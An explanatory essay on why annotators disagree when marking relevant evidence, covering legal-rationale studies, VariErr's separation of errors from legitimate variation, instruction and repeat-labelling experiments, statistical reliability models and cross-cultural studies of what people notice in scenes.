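The lawyers said they lacked context. The team had told them which articles the applicant invoked, but not which allegation was the main one or which part of an article was at issue. Article 6, on the right to a fair trial, has many parts. A complaint about how long a trial took depends on dates, whereas one about access to a lawyer depends on different facts.

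### What the proxies can show

Nobody can measure a cause such as legal uncertainty directly, so Xu and colleagues used proxies, meaning recorded features of a case that they expected to accompany a particular cause. They compared agreement in pairs with and without each feature. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature were unrelated to agreement.

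| Feature | Intended as a sign of | Mean kappa without it | Mean kappa with it | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allegation missing from the court's metadata | Missing context | 0.278 | 0.086 | 0.000008 |
| Article 6 | Missing context | 0.260 | 0.150 | 0.020 |
| Judges' vote was split | Legal uncertainty | 0.218 | 0.344 | 0.002 |
| Court listed it as a key case | Legal uncertainty | 0.242 | 0.249 | 0.856 |
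| Only one lawyer already knew the case | Subjectivity | 0.239 | 0.260 | 0.651 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that the disagreement came mainly from underspecification, and the largest difference supports this. The "missing" allegations were missing from the court's database, which tends to record the main allegation and omit subsidiary ones. The lawyers knew about them because the team had rebuilt the list from the judgments before the lawyers began the 40 cases. The team treated an allegation's absence from the database as a sign that it was subsidiary. On this account, the lawyers' problem was that nobody had told them these allegations were subsidiary.

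Another explanation is that the text contained less evidence for subsidiary allegations. The team warns in its guidelines that court officials have already trimmed the facts. If the officials trimmed them with the main complaint in mind, the lawyers may have had little evidence to agree on, and better instructions would not have helped. The team didn't give the lawyers the missing context and then measure agreement again, so the data can't rule this out.

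The evidence for the other proxies is weaker. The team ran seven tests, which raises the risk that at least one would look significant by chance. A common correction divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.007. The results for missing allegations and split votes meet this stricter cut-off, but those for Article 6 and the number of paragraphs in a case don't. The number of paragraphs had a correlation of −0.27 with agreement, so it accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation.

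The lawyers agreed more when the judges had split, which was the opposite of what the team expected. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law had settled by the time the lawyers read the cases. That is possible, but the cases dated from 2019 to 2022 and the paper came out in 2023, so the law had little time to settle. Perhaps a split vote is a sign that a case centred on one conspicuous dispute, and both lawyers marked the facts about it. The result shows how uncertain the link between a proxy, such as a split vote, and a cause of disagreement can be.

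Xu and colleagues also report the seventh test inconsistently. They write that the lawyers agreed more about the relevant facts when they predicted different outcomes, with a mean kappa of 0.341 against 0.225. But 0.341 is the figure for pairs coded 1, and they say they coded a pair as 1 when both lawyers made the same prediction. By that definition, the lawyers agreed more when their predictions matched, as the team had originally expected.

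The paper's own averages suggest that the definition is the mistake. The mean for all pairs is 0.24, which is much closer to 0.225 than to 0.341, so few pairs can have been coded 1:

- share of pairs coded 1 = (0.24 − 0.225) / (0.341 − 0.225) = 0.13, or about 10 of the 76

The number is at most 14, even allowing for rounding. If those were the pairs with matching predictions, two specialists would have made opposite predictions in more than 60 of 76 pairs, whereas two people tossing coins would differ in about 38. More likely by far, 1 meant different predictions. Xu and colleagues' *Dataset Card for VECHR* (2023) lists fields for both lawyers' marks but not for their predictions, so the released data can't confirm this.

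So the lawyers probably did agree more on the facts when they disagreed about the outcome. The lawyers told the team they might have picked out the same facts but interpreted them differently. However, this result is based on about ten pairs, and its p-value of 0.038 isn't significant after correcting for seven tests.

Xu and colleagues also compared the lawyers with AI models that predicted the court's decisions. Kappa between the models and the lawyers was only 0.09 to 0.12. Giving the models the text of the relevant article raised their prediction score, a form of F1, from about 0.66 to 0.74, but kappa rose by less than 0.01. The models predicted outcomes better without relying much more on the facts the lawyers chose. These figures come from small, older models built on BERT, and they depend on Integrated Gradient, the method whose scores varied most with the wording in Chiang and Lee's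 experiment. But *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques for explaining ECtHR* (2026) tested two other ways of extracting a model's reasons on new cases from the same court, and found that the reasons still differed substantially from those of legal experts.

### The same documents for different uses

A better test of underspecification would change the purpose of a question and keep the people and documents the same. Cuadra and Katter (1967) did this for document search in *Opening the Black Box of 'Relevance'*. They asked 140 people to rate how relevant nine abstracts were to several short statements of what a searcher needed. The same people then rated them again, each imagining one of fourteen intended uses for the documents. The use they imagined had a "marked effect" on their ratings.

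The changes in ratings depended on the use. Doing the task twice might change some ratings, but it wouldn't explain that pattern. The experiment therefore supports a causal claim that the study of the lawyers could not. Cuadra and Katter thought that when nobody states a purpose, judges supply their own. Cuadra and Katter called this an implicit use orientation. Two judges can then give different ratings because they are unknowingly answering different questions. Cuadra and Katter warned that researchers had been taking relevance ratings at face value when uncontrolled conditions might be affecting them.

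They also hoped to find out when one person can accurately adopt another's purpose. An AI assistant has to do this whenever a user asks a question without saying what the answer is for.

### Whether better instructions would solve the problem

Detailed instructions can greatly reduce the disagreement that an unclear question causes. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) reports an experiment on hate speech rather than relevance, in which three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 posts as hateful or not. Agreement (kappa) was 0.20 in the group that gave personal opinions and 0.78 in the group that applied detailed guidelines. A short definition didn't help, as the group that received one had a kappa of 0.15.

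According to the paper, agreement was higher because the guidelines led people to apply a specified belief in place of their own. These people may have disagreed about what is hateful as much as the first group did. If so, the higher kappa measures how consistently they applied someone else's definition.

Detailed instructions don't always improve agreement. Webber (2012), in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, tested them on documents from a mock lawsuit. Two assessors looked for all documents about the destruction or retention of evidence. For some documents they had only a general description of the topic, and for others they also had five pages of guidelines by an experienced lawyer, with examples. Kappa was 0.519 with the general description alone and 0.528 with the guidelines added. One assessor moved closer to the official judgements and the other moved further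 away, but neither change was statistically significant. Webber, Toth and Desamito (2012), in *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement*, published the same conclusion.

This experiment used one topic, one set of guidelines and two secondary-school students, so it can't show that instructions never help. Webber had also chosen the sample size to detect a rise in kappa of about 0.23, so he could easily have missed a smaller one, but a rise as large as the one in the hate speech experiment would have been hard to miss. Webber wondered whether people can't put their idea of relevance fully into writing, or whether readers can't keep so many instructions in mind. However, in *Identifying Re-finding Difficulty from User Query Logs*, Sadeghi, Blanco and colleagues found that 12 assessors agreed significantly more when they had detailed guidelines. The assessors had to spot when someone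 was struggling to find a document again, which may be easier to define than relevance.

Very specific instructions can also frustrate relevance judges and make them less sure of their answers, as Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues had learned from earlier work. In *Crowd vs. Expert* (2018), they used a short description instead and changed the order of the work. When judges finished one search topic before starting the next, their majority verdict matched the official judgement for 78.1 per cent of documents, compared with 67.3 per cent when the topics were mixed. The team's explanation is that judges need practice with a topic to settle on what it covers and how relevant a document has to be. People may learn some of what a question means more easily from cases than from a definition.

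Instructions that raise agreement may do so by narrowing the question. Chiang and Lee's removal test is an example. Suppose Mary's menu includes both roast chicken and a soup made with chicken stock, and annotators have to mark the words that show the dinner contains something she can't eat. Removing either dish would leave them just as confident, because the other also contains chicken. Annotators who applied the test strictly to each dish would therefore agree perfectly and mark neither. The instruction to mark anything that "supports" the answer is vaguer, but it allows them to mark both.

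Narrowing the question is harmless when the missing detail has a right answer that someone can look up. For example, an applicant to the human-rights court either complained about the length of the trial or didn't. Telling the lawyers which would direct them to the question the court had to answer, without making anyone give up a reasonable view. But there may be nothing to look up when the question is what makes a film good or which considerations matter in a moral dilemma. Whoever writes the instructions then chooses one reasonable reading and excludes the others.

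Some rules only replace one disagreement with another. Xu and colleagues told the lawyers to mark a repeated event once if a single example was enough for the legal assessment, but every time if the repetition was legally decisive. To apply this rule, a lawyer first has to decide what the outcome of the case depends on, and two lawyers may disagree about that.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item, because most projects lose this information. The record would show whether two people marked a passage under the same rule. It would also help a developer judge whether high agreement came from a shared sense of what mattered or from a rule about what to leave out. It would not reveal every cause of disagreement, because annotators also make mistakes, which the VariErr dataset is meant to separate from legitimate variation,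 and experts and novices may notice different things even when the question is precise.

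## Telling mistakes from legitimate differences

Suppose Mary's host asks Ann and Ben to mark every line on the menu that he should point out to her. A note at the bottom reads, "We also use the soup pan for chicken." Ann marks the note and Ben doesn't. Nobody can tell what kind of disagreement this is without knowing Ben's reason, which could be any of these:

- Ben misread "chicken" as "chickpeas". This is an annotation error, meaning a label or mark that someone gives, or leaves out, for a reason that does not hold up. Slips of the hand and misunderstood instructions are also errors.
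- Ben thought the kitchen cooks chicken in the pan on other days, while Ann thought the soup goes into a pan still greasy from the chicken. The note supports both readings, so this is ambiguity.
- Ben and Ann both think the cook washes the pan and that a tiny risk remains. Ann believes a guest with an allergy should hear about any risk, and Ben believes that constant warnings about tiny risks teach people to ignore warnings. They agree about what the note means and weigh it differently, so this is a difference of perspective.

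Ambiguity and differences of perspective both lead to legitimate variation, where people's labels differ but each has a valid reason. Ben's copy of the menu looks the same in all three cases, but the host should respond to each differently. The host can correct a misreading or rewrite an unclear note, but if Ann and Ben have different standards, he has to decide which to follow.

It isn't always clear whether a disagreement is a mistake or a legitimate difference. If Ben leaves the note unmarked because he thinks traces of chicken can't hurt anyone, he may describe this as his view of what matters, but that view depends on a medical claim that could be false. Someone has to decide whether a reason is valid, and people may disagree about that too.

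### The VariErr procedure

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors from legitimate variation by collecting people's reasons for their answers and later asking whether those reasons made sense. They used natural language inference, the task behind e-SNLI, whose three possible answers are entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction and neutral. The 500 sentence pairs came from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

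1. Four annotators, who were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author, gave each pair one or more labels. They wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label, which produced 1,933 explanations. They could also answer "I don't know", and the team set those 331 answers aside.
2. At least a month later, the same four people judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own. They saw all the explanations for a pair together, without names, and said whether each one made sense for its label. This gave 7,732 judgements.
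3. The team called an explanation self-validated if its author still accepted it, and peer-validated if at least two of the other three annotators did. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the first sentence gives only a lower limit, and all four later accepted their explanations. One chose entailment and wrote, "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper," which everyone later rejected, including the annotator who wrote it. The fourth chose contradiction because the text mentions 5 or 6 cents and not $5, but later rejected that explanation, although two of the others accepted it. Entailment and contradiction therefore both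 count as errors under the team's definition, but a majority vote among the other annotators would have kept contradiction.

The team calculated agreement on the labels for all the explanations, and then separately for those that passed each test. (The version of Krippendorff's alpha they used gives partial credit when two people's sets of labels overlap.)

| Explanations included | Number | Different labels per pair | Alpha |
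| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Self-validated | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Peer-validated | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The annotators withdrew about one explanation in nine, but afterwards the average pair still had 1.5 labels that at least one annotator would defend. This means that many of the original disagreements were mistakes and many were legitimate differences.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that 188 of the 500 pairs, or 37.6 per cent, contained a self-identified error. This seems too high under their own definition. Self-validation reduced the number of different labels from 878 to 749, so there were 129 errors, which could affect at most 129 pairs, or about a quarter of the total. The figure of 188 probably counts every pair in which someone withdrew an explanation, even if another person still defended the same label.

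### How much the second round can show

The rise to 0.69 comes partly from how peer validation works. If three annotators label a pair neutral and a fourth labels it contradiction, all for good reasons, the contradiction label disappears when the three don't find the fourth person's reason convincing. Agreement then becomes perfect, although nobody made a mistake or changed their mind. This could easily happen. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) cites earlier research showing that people judge explanations more harshly when they disagree with the label. For neutral labels, peers in VariErr rejected 92 explanations that the annotators who wrote them still accepted. Some were presumably mistakes that those annotators couldn't see, and others may have been reasonable minority readings.

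The figure of 0.50 is better evidence because annotators withdrew only their own explanations, but they did so after reading everyone else's. Removing the names hid who had written each explanation, but not how many people had chosen each label. The annotator who withdrew the "5 or 6 cents" explanation may have realised that a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum, or may have deferred to the two people who had chosen neutral. No comparison group reviewed its own explanations without seeing the others, so the study can't separate the two effects.

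Annotators sometimes agree more when they score the same texts a second time. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts again, and the two sets of new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with each annotator's own earlier scores (0.58 and 0.42).

Self-validation also depends on how readily people admit mistakes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the VariErr data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* and found that the chance of an annotator rejecting their own explanation varied a great deal between annotators and hardly at all between sentence pairs. In their model, a typical annotator rejects about 7 per cent of their own explanations, while annotators one standard deviation below and above the average would reject about 2 and 21 per cent. These numbers are very rough because there were only four annotators,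 but they suggest that the count of errors would have been quite different with four other people. Self-validation also cannot catch mistakes that come from a misconception the annotator still holds.

Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, tested whether removing the withdrawn labels improved the data. They trained two small language models on the VariErr labels, with and without the self-identified errors, to predict how 100 crowd workers had divided their labels on other sentence pairs. Removing the errors made the predictions worse. For both models, the gap between the predicted and actual divisions rose from 0.17 to 0.25, where 0 is a perfect match. Some of the withdrawn labels may have been legitimate, or crowd workers may make the same mistakes as the four annotators. Removing labels may also have made the training data look more unanimous than a crowd of 100 ever is. The result shows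 that predicting a crowd's answers and removing errors are different goals, not that the procedure failed.

### What a version for relevance marks would require

In VariErr, people chose labels, and no study appears to have applied the whole procedure to relevance marks. The main difficulty would be omissions. Each VariErr explanation supports a label somebody chose, but when Ben leaves a line of the menu unmarked, he writes nothing. He may have missed the line, misread it, or considered and dismissed it. Asking him to justify every unmarked line would take too long. A practical compromise is to show him only the lines somebody else marked and ask why he left them out, though this would miss any line everybody overlooked.

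An annotator may leave out a line because another line already covers it. That reason would have to count as valid if the instructions ask only for enough evidence, but if they ask for all the evidence, it shows that the annotator misunderstood the task.

Judges would also need to assess whole facts or sentences rather than exact strings of words. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one person marked the functions of passages in the same ancient texts several times. In two of the texts, the person started a given function at the same place in different rounds no more often than chance, but started it one piece earlier or later about twice as often as chance. An exact comparison would count such a shift as a disagreement, though the person may not have changed their mind about the passage's function.

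Two sets of marks can have little in common even if both are defensible. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers checked marks that language models had made to identify errors in computer-written text and propaganda techniques. The marks they judged correct overlapped with the human marks by only 24 per cent. When they checked 108 of the human marks in the same way, they judged 45.3 per cent correct. Nobody repeated the checks independently, so these percentages are tentative. Still, a developer with only the overlap score might have blamed the models for all the difference.

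The reasons should come from the people who made the marks. Xu and colleagues had two human-rights lawyers predict each outcome themselves because experts may give biased reasons for a verdict they disagree with. To account for conformity, annotators could review their own marks twice, once before seeing anyone else's reasons and once after. Changes in the first review would mostly correct slips or reflect second thoughts, while further changes in the second would show other people's influence.

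All this would take a lot of time. The four VariErr annotators each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per sentence pair. The lawyers' cases were far longer than a pair of sentences.

### Asking the same person twice

A cheaper test is to give people the same items again after they have had time to forget their answers. Someone with a settled view should repeat it, while someone who was guessing or found the item ambiguous may not. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, turned this idea into a two-way classification:

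| | People disagree with one another | People agree with one another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each person repeats their answer | Different perspectives | Straightforward item |
| People change their answers | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work | Systematic errors or a change in values |

Researchers chose 50 items from each of four datasets, covering offensive language, sentiment, natural language inference and whether a word refers to something. All the items had previously produced a lot of disagreement. Sixteen crowd workers labelled them twice, two weeks apart, and repeated their own answers 74.2 per cent of the time. Even the most consistent worker did so only 81.5 per cent of the time. Different workers gave the same answer as each other 66.7 per cent of the time.

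If the workers had no stable differences, and each picked an answer afresh with the same probabilities, they would agree with themselves as often as with one another. The gap of 7.5 percentage points is therefore a rough measure of how much their settled views differed. They disagreed with one another on 33.3 per cent of judgements, so settled differences would account for less than a quarter of the disagreement. The items were unusually difficult, so this share may not apply to ordinary material. But a developer who treats every difference between two people as a difference of perspective could be preserving many that come from indecision.

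To test the classification, two researchers read the items and called each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their judgments had no significant relationship with where the items fell in the table. They also struggled to agree with each other, with kappas ranging from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four datasets. The classification may be wrong, or people may be unable to recognise ambiguity and subjectivity by reading an item without the annotator's reasons.

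Repeating an answer doesn't make it right, since a person could misread the same word twice. Changing an answer doesn't prove that the first one was careless either, because the person may have become better at the task in the meantime. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares people's labels for the same texts before and after a period of annotation work.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

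Statistical models can look for errors without any explanations or repeat answers. The best-known comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who were concerned with mistakes in patients' records. Their method estimates how often each observer makes each kind of mistake, even when nobody knows the true answers. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

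1. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing their answers with the current estimate of the truth.
2. Estimate the truth again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Suppose the model has worked out that Ann is right about relevance 90 per cent of the time, and Ben and Cara 60 per cent. Ann marks a line as relevant and the other two don't. If half of all lines are relevant, then

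- probability of these answers if the line is relevant = 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
- probability of these answers if it is not = 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036
- probability that the line is relevant = 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.80

The model's answer matches Ann's rather than the majority's. This makes sense when the question has a correct answer and annotators make mistakes independently. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies such models to anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health and dentists' assessments of teeth.

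But the model has no way to represent a legitimate difference. If Ann regularly marks small risks because she thinks they matter, and most annotators don't, the model will rate her as unreliable and give her less weight on every line, including those where she has noticed something the others missed. It can also treat a shared misunderstanding as correct, because it counts agreement between annotators as evidence that they are right.

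### Different reasons behind the same answer

All of these tests start from a disagreement, so they can miss people who agree for incompatible reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) looked for such cases in LiveNLI, a dataset of 122 sentence pairs with 1,415 explanations from 48 people. At least ten people labeled each pair, highlighted the words most relevant to their explanations and explained their answers.

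In 16 of the pairs, about 13 per cent, people chose the same label for very different reasons. In one, a speaker says they are sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer." One person called this a contradiction because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another called it a contradiction because someone who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer. A measure that compares only labels would show the two in complete agreement.

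The explanations also showed that in 28 of the 122 pairs, people disagreed because they had focused on different parts of a sentence. One sentence claimed that the commentator George Stephanopoulos has a very large following among pundits because of his stance on air strikes. Some annotators considered whether the following was large, and others considered whether air strikes were the reason for it. They had made different judgements about relevance before they chose a label, although nobody had asked them to judge it.

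Jiang and colleagues found only six responses, fewer than one in 200, in which the explanation showed that someone had misread the sentences. VariErr's annotators withdrew 11 per cent of their explanations. The two studies used different annotators and sentence pairs, but their different definitions of a mistake probably explain more of the gap. An outside reader will notice a plain misreading, but annotators reviewing their own explanations may withdraw some that others find sensible. A claim that some percentage of disagreement is error therefore means little unless we know how errors were identified.

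### Automatic separation

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether computer methods could find the 129 errors among the 878 labels. Each method ranked the labels by how likely they were to be errors. A random choice of 100 labels would include about 15 errors. GPT-4's top 100 included 46, and ranking the labels by how many peers had accepted their explanations gave 47. Over the whole ranking, however, GPT-4 did worse than a count of how many of the four annotators had chosen each label. GPT-4 also had access to the human explanations, which most datasets don't include.

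Zuo and colleagues removed the need for human explanations. Four language models wrote reasons for each possible label and then scored how well each reason supported the label. The best model placed 31 errors in its top 100. One problem was that the models wrote explanations for nearly all three labels on every pair, compared with 1.76 for the human annotators. They also mostly gave their reasons high scores when they judged them one at a time. Llama-70B's average score fell from 0.85 to 0.65 when it saw all of its explanations for a pair together. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

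Removing the labels that the models rejected made small models trained on the remaining data better at predicting which labels the crowd had chosen, but usually worse at predicting how the crowd had divided between them. Removing the errors that people had identified in their own work made both kinds of prediction worse.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, take a different approach, intended for ratings on an ordered scale. They have new human annotators do the same task as a language model, and compare how often each differs from an agreed answer. The comparison is supposed to show how much of the model's error comes from the ambiguity of the task:

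- error due to the task = model's error rate × human error rate / (human error rate + model's error rate)

They apply the formula separately to errors of one step on the scale and to larger ones, because calling a highly relevant fact "fairly relevant" does less damage than calling it irrelevant. But the formula uses only the overall error rates. If the people and the model are each wrong on 20 per cent of items, it attributes half of the model's errors to the task, even if the two were wrong on completely different items. Only errors on the same items would suggest that those items were ambiguous. The method also assumes that the agreed answer is correct and that the new annotators make few careless mistakes.

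### One correct answer or several

Datasets have traditionally recorded a single correct label for each item, and researchers have treated disagreement as noise. A growing number of researchers, known as perspectivists, want to keep each annotator's answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition based on this idea, which scores systems on how well they predict both the spread of answers to an item and the answers of individual annotators.

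Chew and colleagues give a precise way to state the dispute. They write the answer that annotator i considers correct for item j as

- μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

where μⱼ is a shared answer and δᵢⱼ is that person's lasting difference of interpretation. The label that the person actually gives also depends on the difficulty of the item, the person's general reliability, and lapses on the day. Someone who believes in one correct answer thinks that δ is zero, or that a dataset should ignore it. A perspectivist thinks that δ is real and worth keeping.

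The best argument for a single answer is that many questions have only one correct answer. A soup either contains chicken or it doesn't, and someone who gets this wrong because they misread the menu has made a mistake. Keeping every label keeps such mistakes too, and some evidence suggests that this does harm. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) trained models to predict how different groups of people would rate the politeness of a text. Models trained on every individual rating did worse than models trained on ratings from which a statistical method had removed the likely errors, and even a simple majority vote often helped. For offensiveness, the choice of method made no significant difference.

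The best argument for keeping several answers is that disagreement often persists where noise should average out. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research on natural language inference in which disagreement remained as researchers collected more ratings. Jiang and colleagues included 12 sentence pairs on which five earlier annotators had all agreed, but new annotators still chose other labels and gave legitimate explanations for them. A majority vote would discard those labels and their explanations.

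Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits individual truths better than a single truth, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. They modelled whether a judge would accept an explanation, and measured how much of the variation came from each source. By their own criterion, individual truths should produce large differences between the writers of explanations, and between particular pairs of writer and judge, compared with differences between items. The variances were 0.02 for writers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items, which is the opposite pattern. The largest variance, 1.16, was between judges. Chew and colleagues count this in favour of individual truths, but a strict judge and a lenient one may agree about the right answer and differ only in how good they require an explanation to be. Some of the variance between pairs may also come from people favouring their own explanations,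 since in four of the 16 pairs the writer and judge were the same person. The team also warns that a shared shortcut or unequal expertise could produce the same statistics as a real difference in perspective.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues see no conflict between removing errors and keeping legitimate variation, and this seems right for relevance judgements. Most of them involve both a factual question with one answer, such as whether the cook washes the pan, and a question of weight that may have several, such as how small a risk deserves a warning. Recording the reasons for each mark would make it possible to correct factual mistakes without settling questions of weight by vote. If only the marks were recorded, Ben's misreading and his considered view of risk would have to be treated in the same way.

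Ivey and colleagues offer a compromise for cases where annotators' reasons weren't recorded. Their model, NUTMEG, extends Dawid and Skene's approach by estimating one correct answer for each group of annotators instead of one for everybody. They tested it on simulated data in which 20 per cent of 150 annotators belonged to a minority that sometimes disagreed with the rest. As the groups disagreed on more items, standard models became steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. The model needs more data for smaller groups. Five labels per item were enough for 92 per cent accuracy when the minority made up 30 per cent of annotators, but a minority of 10 per cent would have needed more than 15. The model also treats anyone who disagrees with their own group's answer as mistaken, so it works only if the groups reflect how people actually differ.

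## Cultural and social differences in what people find relevant

When most people in one group mark an item as relevant and most people in another leave it out, the groups may have legitimately different perspectives, or one group may share a mistake. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because individual slips tend to cancel out in an average. As an example of a shared mistake, guests who learned English abroad might all fail to realise that "stock" on a menu can mean a broth made from chicken bones, so they would agree with one another about the soup and be wrong. A group difference is evidence of a legitimate perspective only if it recurs with new people and new material, and if the people have good reasons for their choices.

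Researchers also need to know what differs. Suppose visitors from one country usually tell Mary about the note saying that the kitchen uses the soup pan for chicken, and visitors from another country rarely do. The quieter visitors may not have looked at the small print, which is a difference in attention. They may have read it but thought it rude to question the cook, which is a difference in description. Or they may have thought the risk too small to matter. Only this last difference is a disagreement about relevance, but most cross-cultural studies measure what people look at or mention.

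### Fish, rocks and eye movements

In the best-known of these studies, *Attending holistically versus analytically* (2001), the psychologists Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett showed Japanese and American participants animated underwater scenes and asked them to report what they had seen. According to CUNY Pressbooks' *Culture and Vision*, the Americans typically began with large, bright, moving objects such as the biggest fish. The Japanese began with the background and reported 60 per cent more about it than the Americans did. They were twice as likely to describe relationships, such as a frog climbing on the weeds.

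These reports can't show whether the two groups saw different things or only talked about different things. Chua, Boland and Nisbett (2005), in *Cultural variation in eye movements during scene perception*, recorded where people looked. Graduate students at the University of Michigan saw 36 pictures for three seconds each and rated how much they liked them. Each picture had one main animal or object against a detailed background. The team analysed data from 21 American and 24 Chinese students. On average, the Americans looked at the main object 118 milliseconds sooner, and the Chinese looked at the background more often.

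In a later memory test, the Chinese participants were less likely than the Americans to recognise a familiar object on a new background, much as Masuda and Nisbett had found with Japanese participants. Chua and colleagues concluded that differences in where people look probably underlie the differences in memory. Their data offer little support for this conclusion, since only two of the 18 correlations they calculated between eye movements and memory were even marginally significant.

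Other teams have had trouble reproducing the eye-movement result. In 2007, Keith Rayner and colleagues found little evidence that culture affected how American and Chinese viewers looked at scenes. According to *Cultural Adaptation of Visual Attention*, Boland, Chua and Nisbett replied that Rayner's pictures contained several objects instead of one, which could have hidden the difference. But in 2009, Evans, Rotello, Li and Rayner used the same materials as Chua's team and still found no difference, so the choice of pictures can't explain their result. In *Culture Modulates Eye-Movements to Visual Novelty* (2009), however, Goh, Tan and Park did find differences between Chinese Singaporeans and white Americans who watched pictures with changing objects and backgrounds.

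The task may explain some of the conflict. Senzaki, Masuda and Ishii (2014), in *When Is Perception Top-Down and When Is It Not?*, made new versions of the underwater scenes with brighter, faster fish. When 35 Canadian and 34 Japanese students simply watched, the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they looked at the fish and the background. Another 31 Canadians and 35 Japanese knew they would have to describe each scene for a minute afterwards. Among these students, the Japanese looked longer at the background and less at the fish than the Canadians did.

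Their descriptions differed in the same way. Over eight videos, the Canadians mentioned the fish in their opening sentence 4.9 times on average and the background 2.7 times, while the Japanese mentioned the fish 3.1 times and the background 4.6 times. People who talked more about the background also tended to look at it more (a correlation of 0.61). People may look for what they expect to talk about, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the participants in the studies by Chua's and Goh's teams didn't have to describe anything. Groups of about 35 are also too small to rule out a modest cultural difference among people who are just watching.

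Some researchers have claimed more broadly that East Asians perceive things as wholes and Westerners as separate parts. Preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to a plan before they collect the data, have given this claim little support. *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?* (Hakim, Simons and colleagues, 2017) repeated three well-known experiments with a much larger sample of American students and Asian students living in the United States, and reports little evidence of consistent differences. *Investigating the Geography of Thought Across Eleven Countries* (Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues, 2025) tested how 993 university students picked out small shapes or recognised the larger patterns that the shapes formed. Countries differed, but not in the expected way. *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that "Western" respondents favor analytic thinking* (University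 of the Philippines, 2026) adds that the Filipino results closely resembled the Slovak ones. Neither study asked anyone to describe a scene, so they count against the general theory but not against Masuda and Nisbett's result about descriptions.

### Grammar and the habit of starting with the setting

The difference in descriptions may have more to do with language than with a shared Asian culture. In *Linguistic versus cultural relativity* (2012), Tajima and Duffield found that Japanese speakers mentioned and remembered more of the background than English or Chinese speakers. They attribute this to the structure of Japanese sentences.

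*Does Language Matter?* (2016) extended the comparison to Korean, which, like Japanese, usually puts the setting before the main subject. Thirty speakers each of English, Chinese and Korean described three pictures and then answered questions about them.

| Language | Background details mentioned | Score on the recall test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 5.10 | 5.90 |
| Chinese | 7.70 | 5.73 |
| Korean | 10.97 | 6.33 |

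The Korean speakers mentioned more than twice as many background details as the English speakers, but their recall scores didn't differ significantly. So people can differ greatly in what they mention without a detectable difference in what they remember. However, the recall test was short. The researchers also didn't compare how many details people gave about the main subjects, so the Korean speakers may just have written fuller descriptions. Word order doesn't easily explain the gap between Chinese and English speakers, because both languages usually mention the main subject first.

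Manners may also affect where people put their main point. According to *Does Language Matter?*, Korean and Japanese speakers consider it more polite to give the background first. A Korean guest who spends three sentences on the restaurant before mentioning the chicken may think the chicken is the most important part.

These experiments asked people for a description, not for what mattered, and usually didn't say what the description was for. Cuadra and Katter had argued that people who judge relevance without a stated purpose supply their own. Culture may affect which purpose they supply. If so, some of the difference comes from not telling people the purpose, and stating one clearly should reduce it. For example, Japanese and American participants would presumably both study the rocks if they were looking for a ring that a diver had dropped.

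### What captions mention in 31 languages

Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, compared captions that people had written for the same 3,600 photographs in 31 languages. They calculated how often the captions mention something that is visible in the picture:

- mention rate = number of captions in a language that mention the thing / number of captions in that language for the same picture

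One photograph shows Balinese dancers. Both Indonesian captions mention a dancer (a rate of 1), but only one of the three Dutch captions does (a rate of 0.33). The other two Dutch captions describe a traditional costume at a performance.

Averaged across pictures and languages, captions mentioned animals at a rate of about 0.69, food at 0.67 and people at 0.66, compared with 0.11 for bags and 0.07 for jewellery. Languages varied most in how often captions mentioned the sky, followed by plants and mountains, which fits the finding that groups differ mainly over the background. Patterns were more similar among languages from nearby places (correlation 0.34) and languages with a common ancestor (0.26), but both correlations were weak.

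Berger and Ponti warn that the collection had only two annotators per language, so if captions in one language rarely mention the sky, the reason could be the habits of two people rather than a national difference. To compare English and Japanese more closely, they used a much larger collection, with about 120,000 pictures and roughly five captions per picture in each language. In that collection, Japanese captions mentioned clothing far more often than English ones did.

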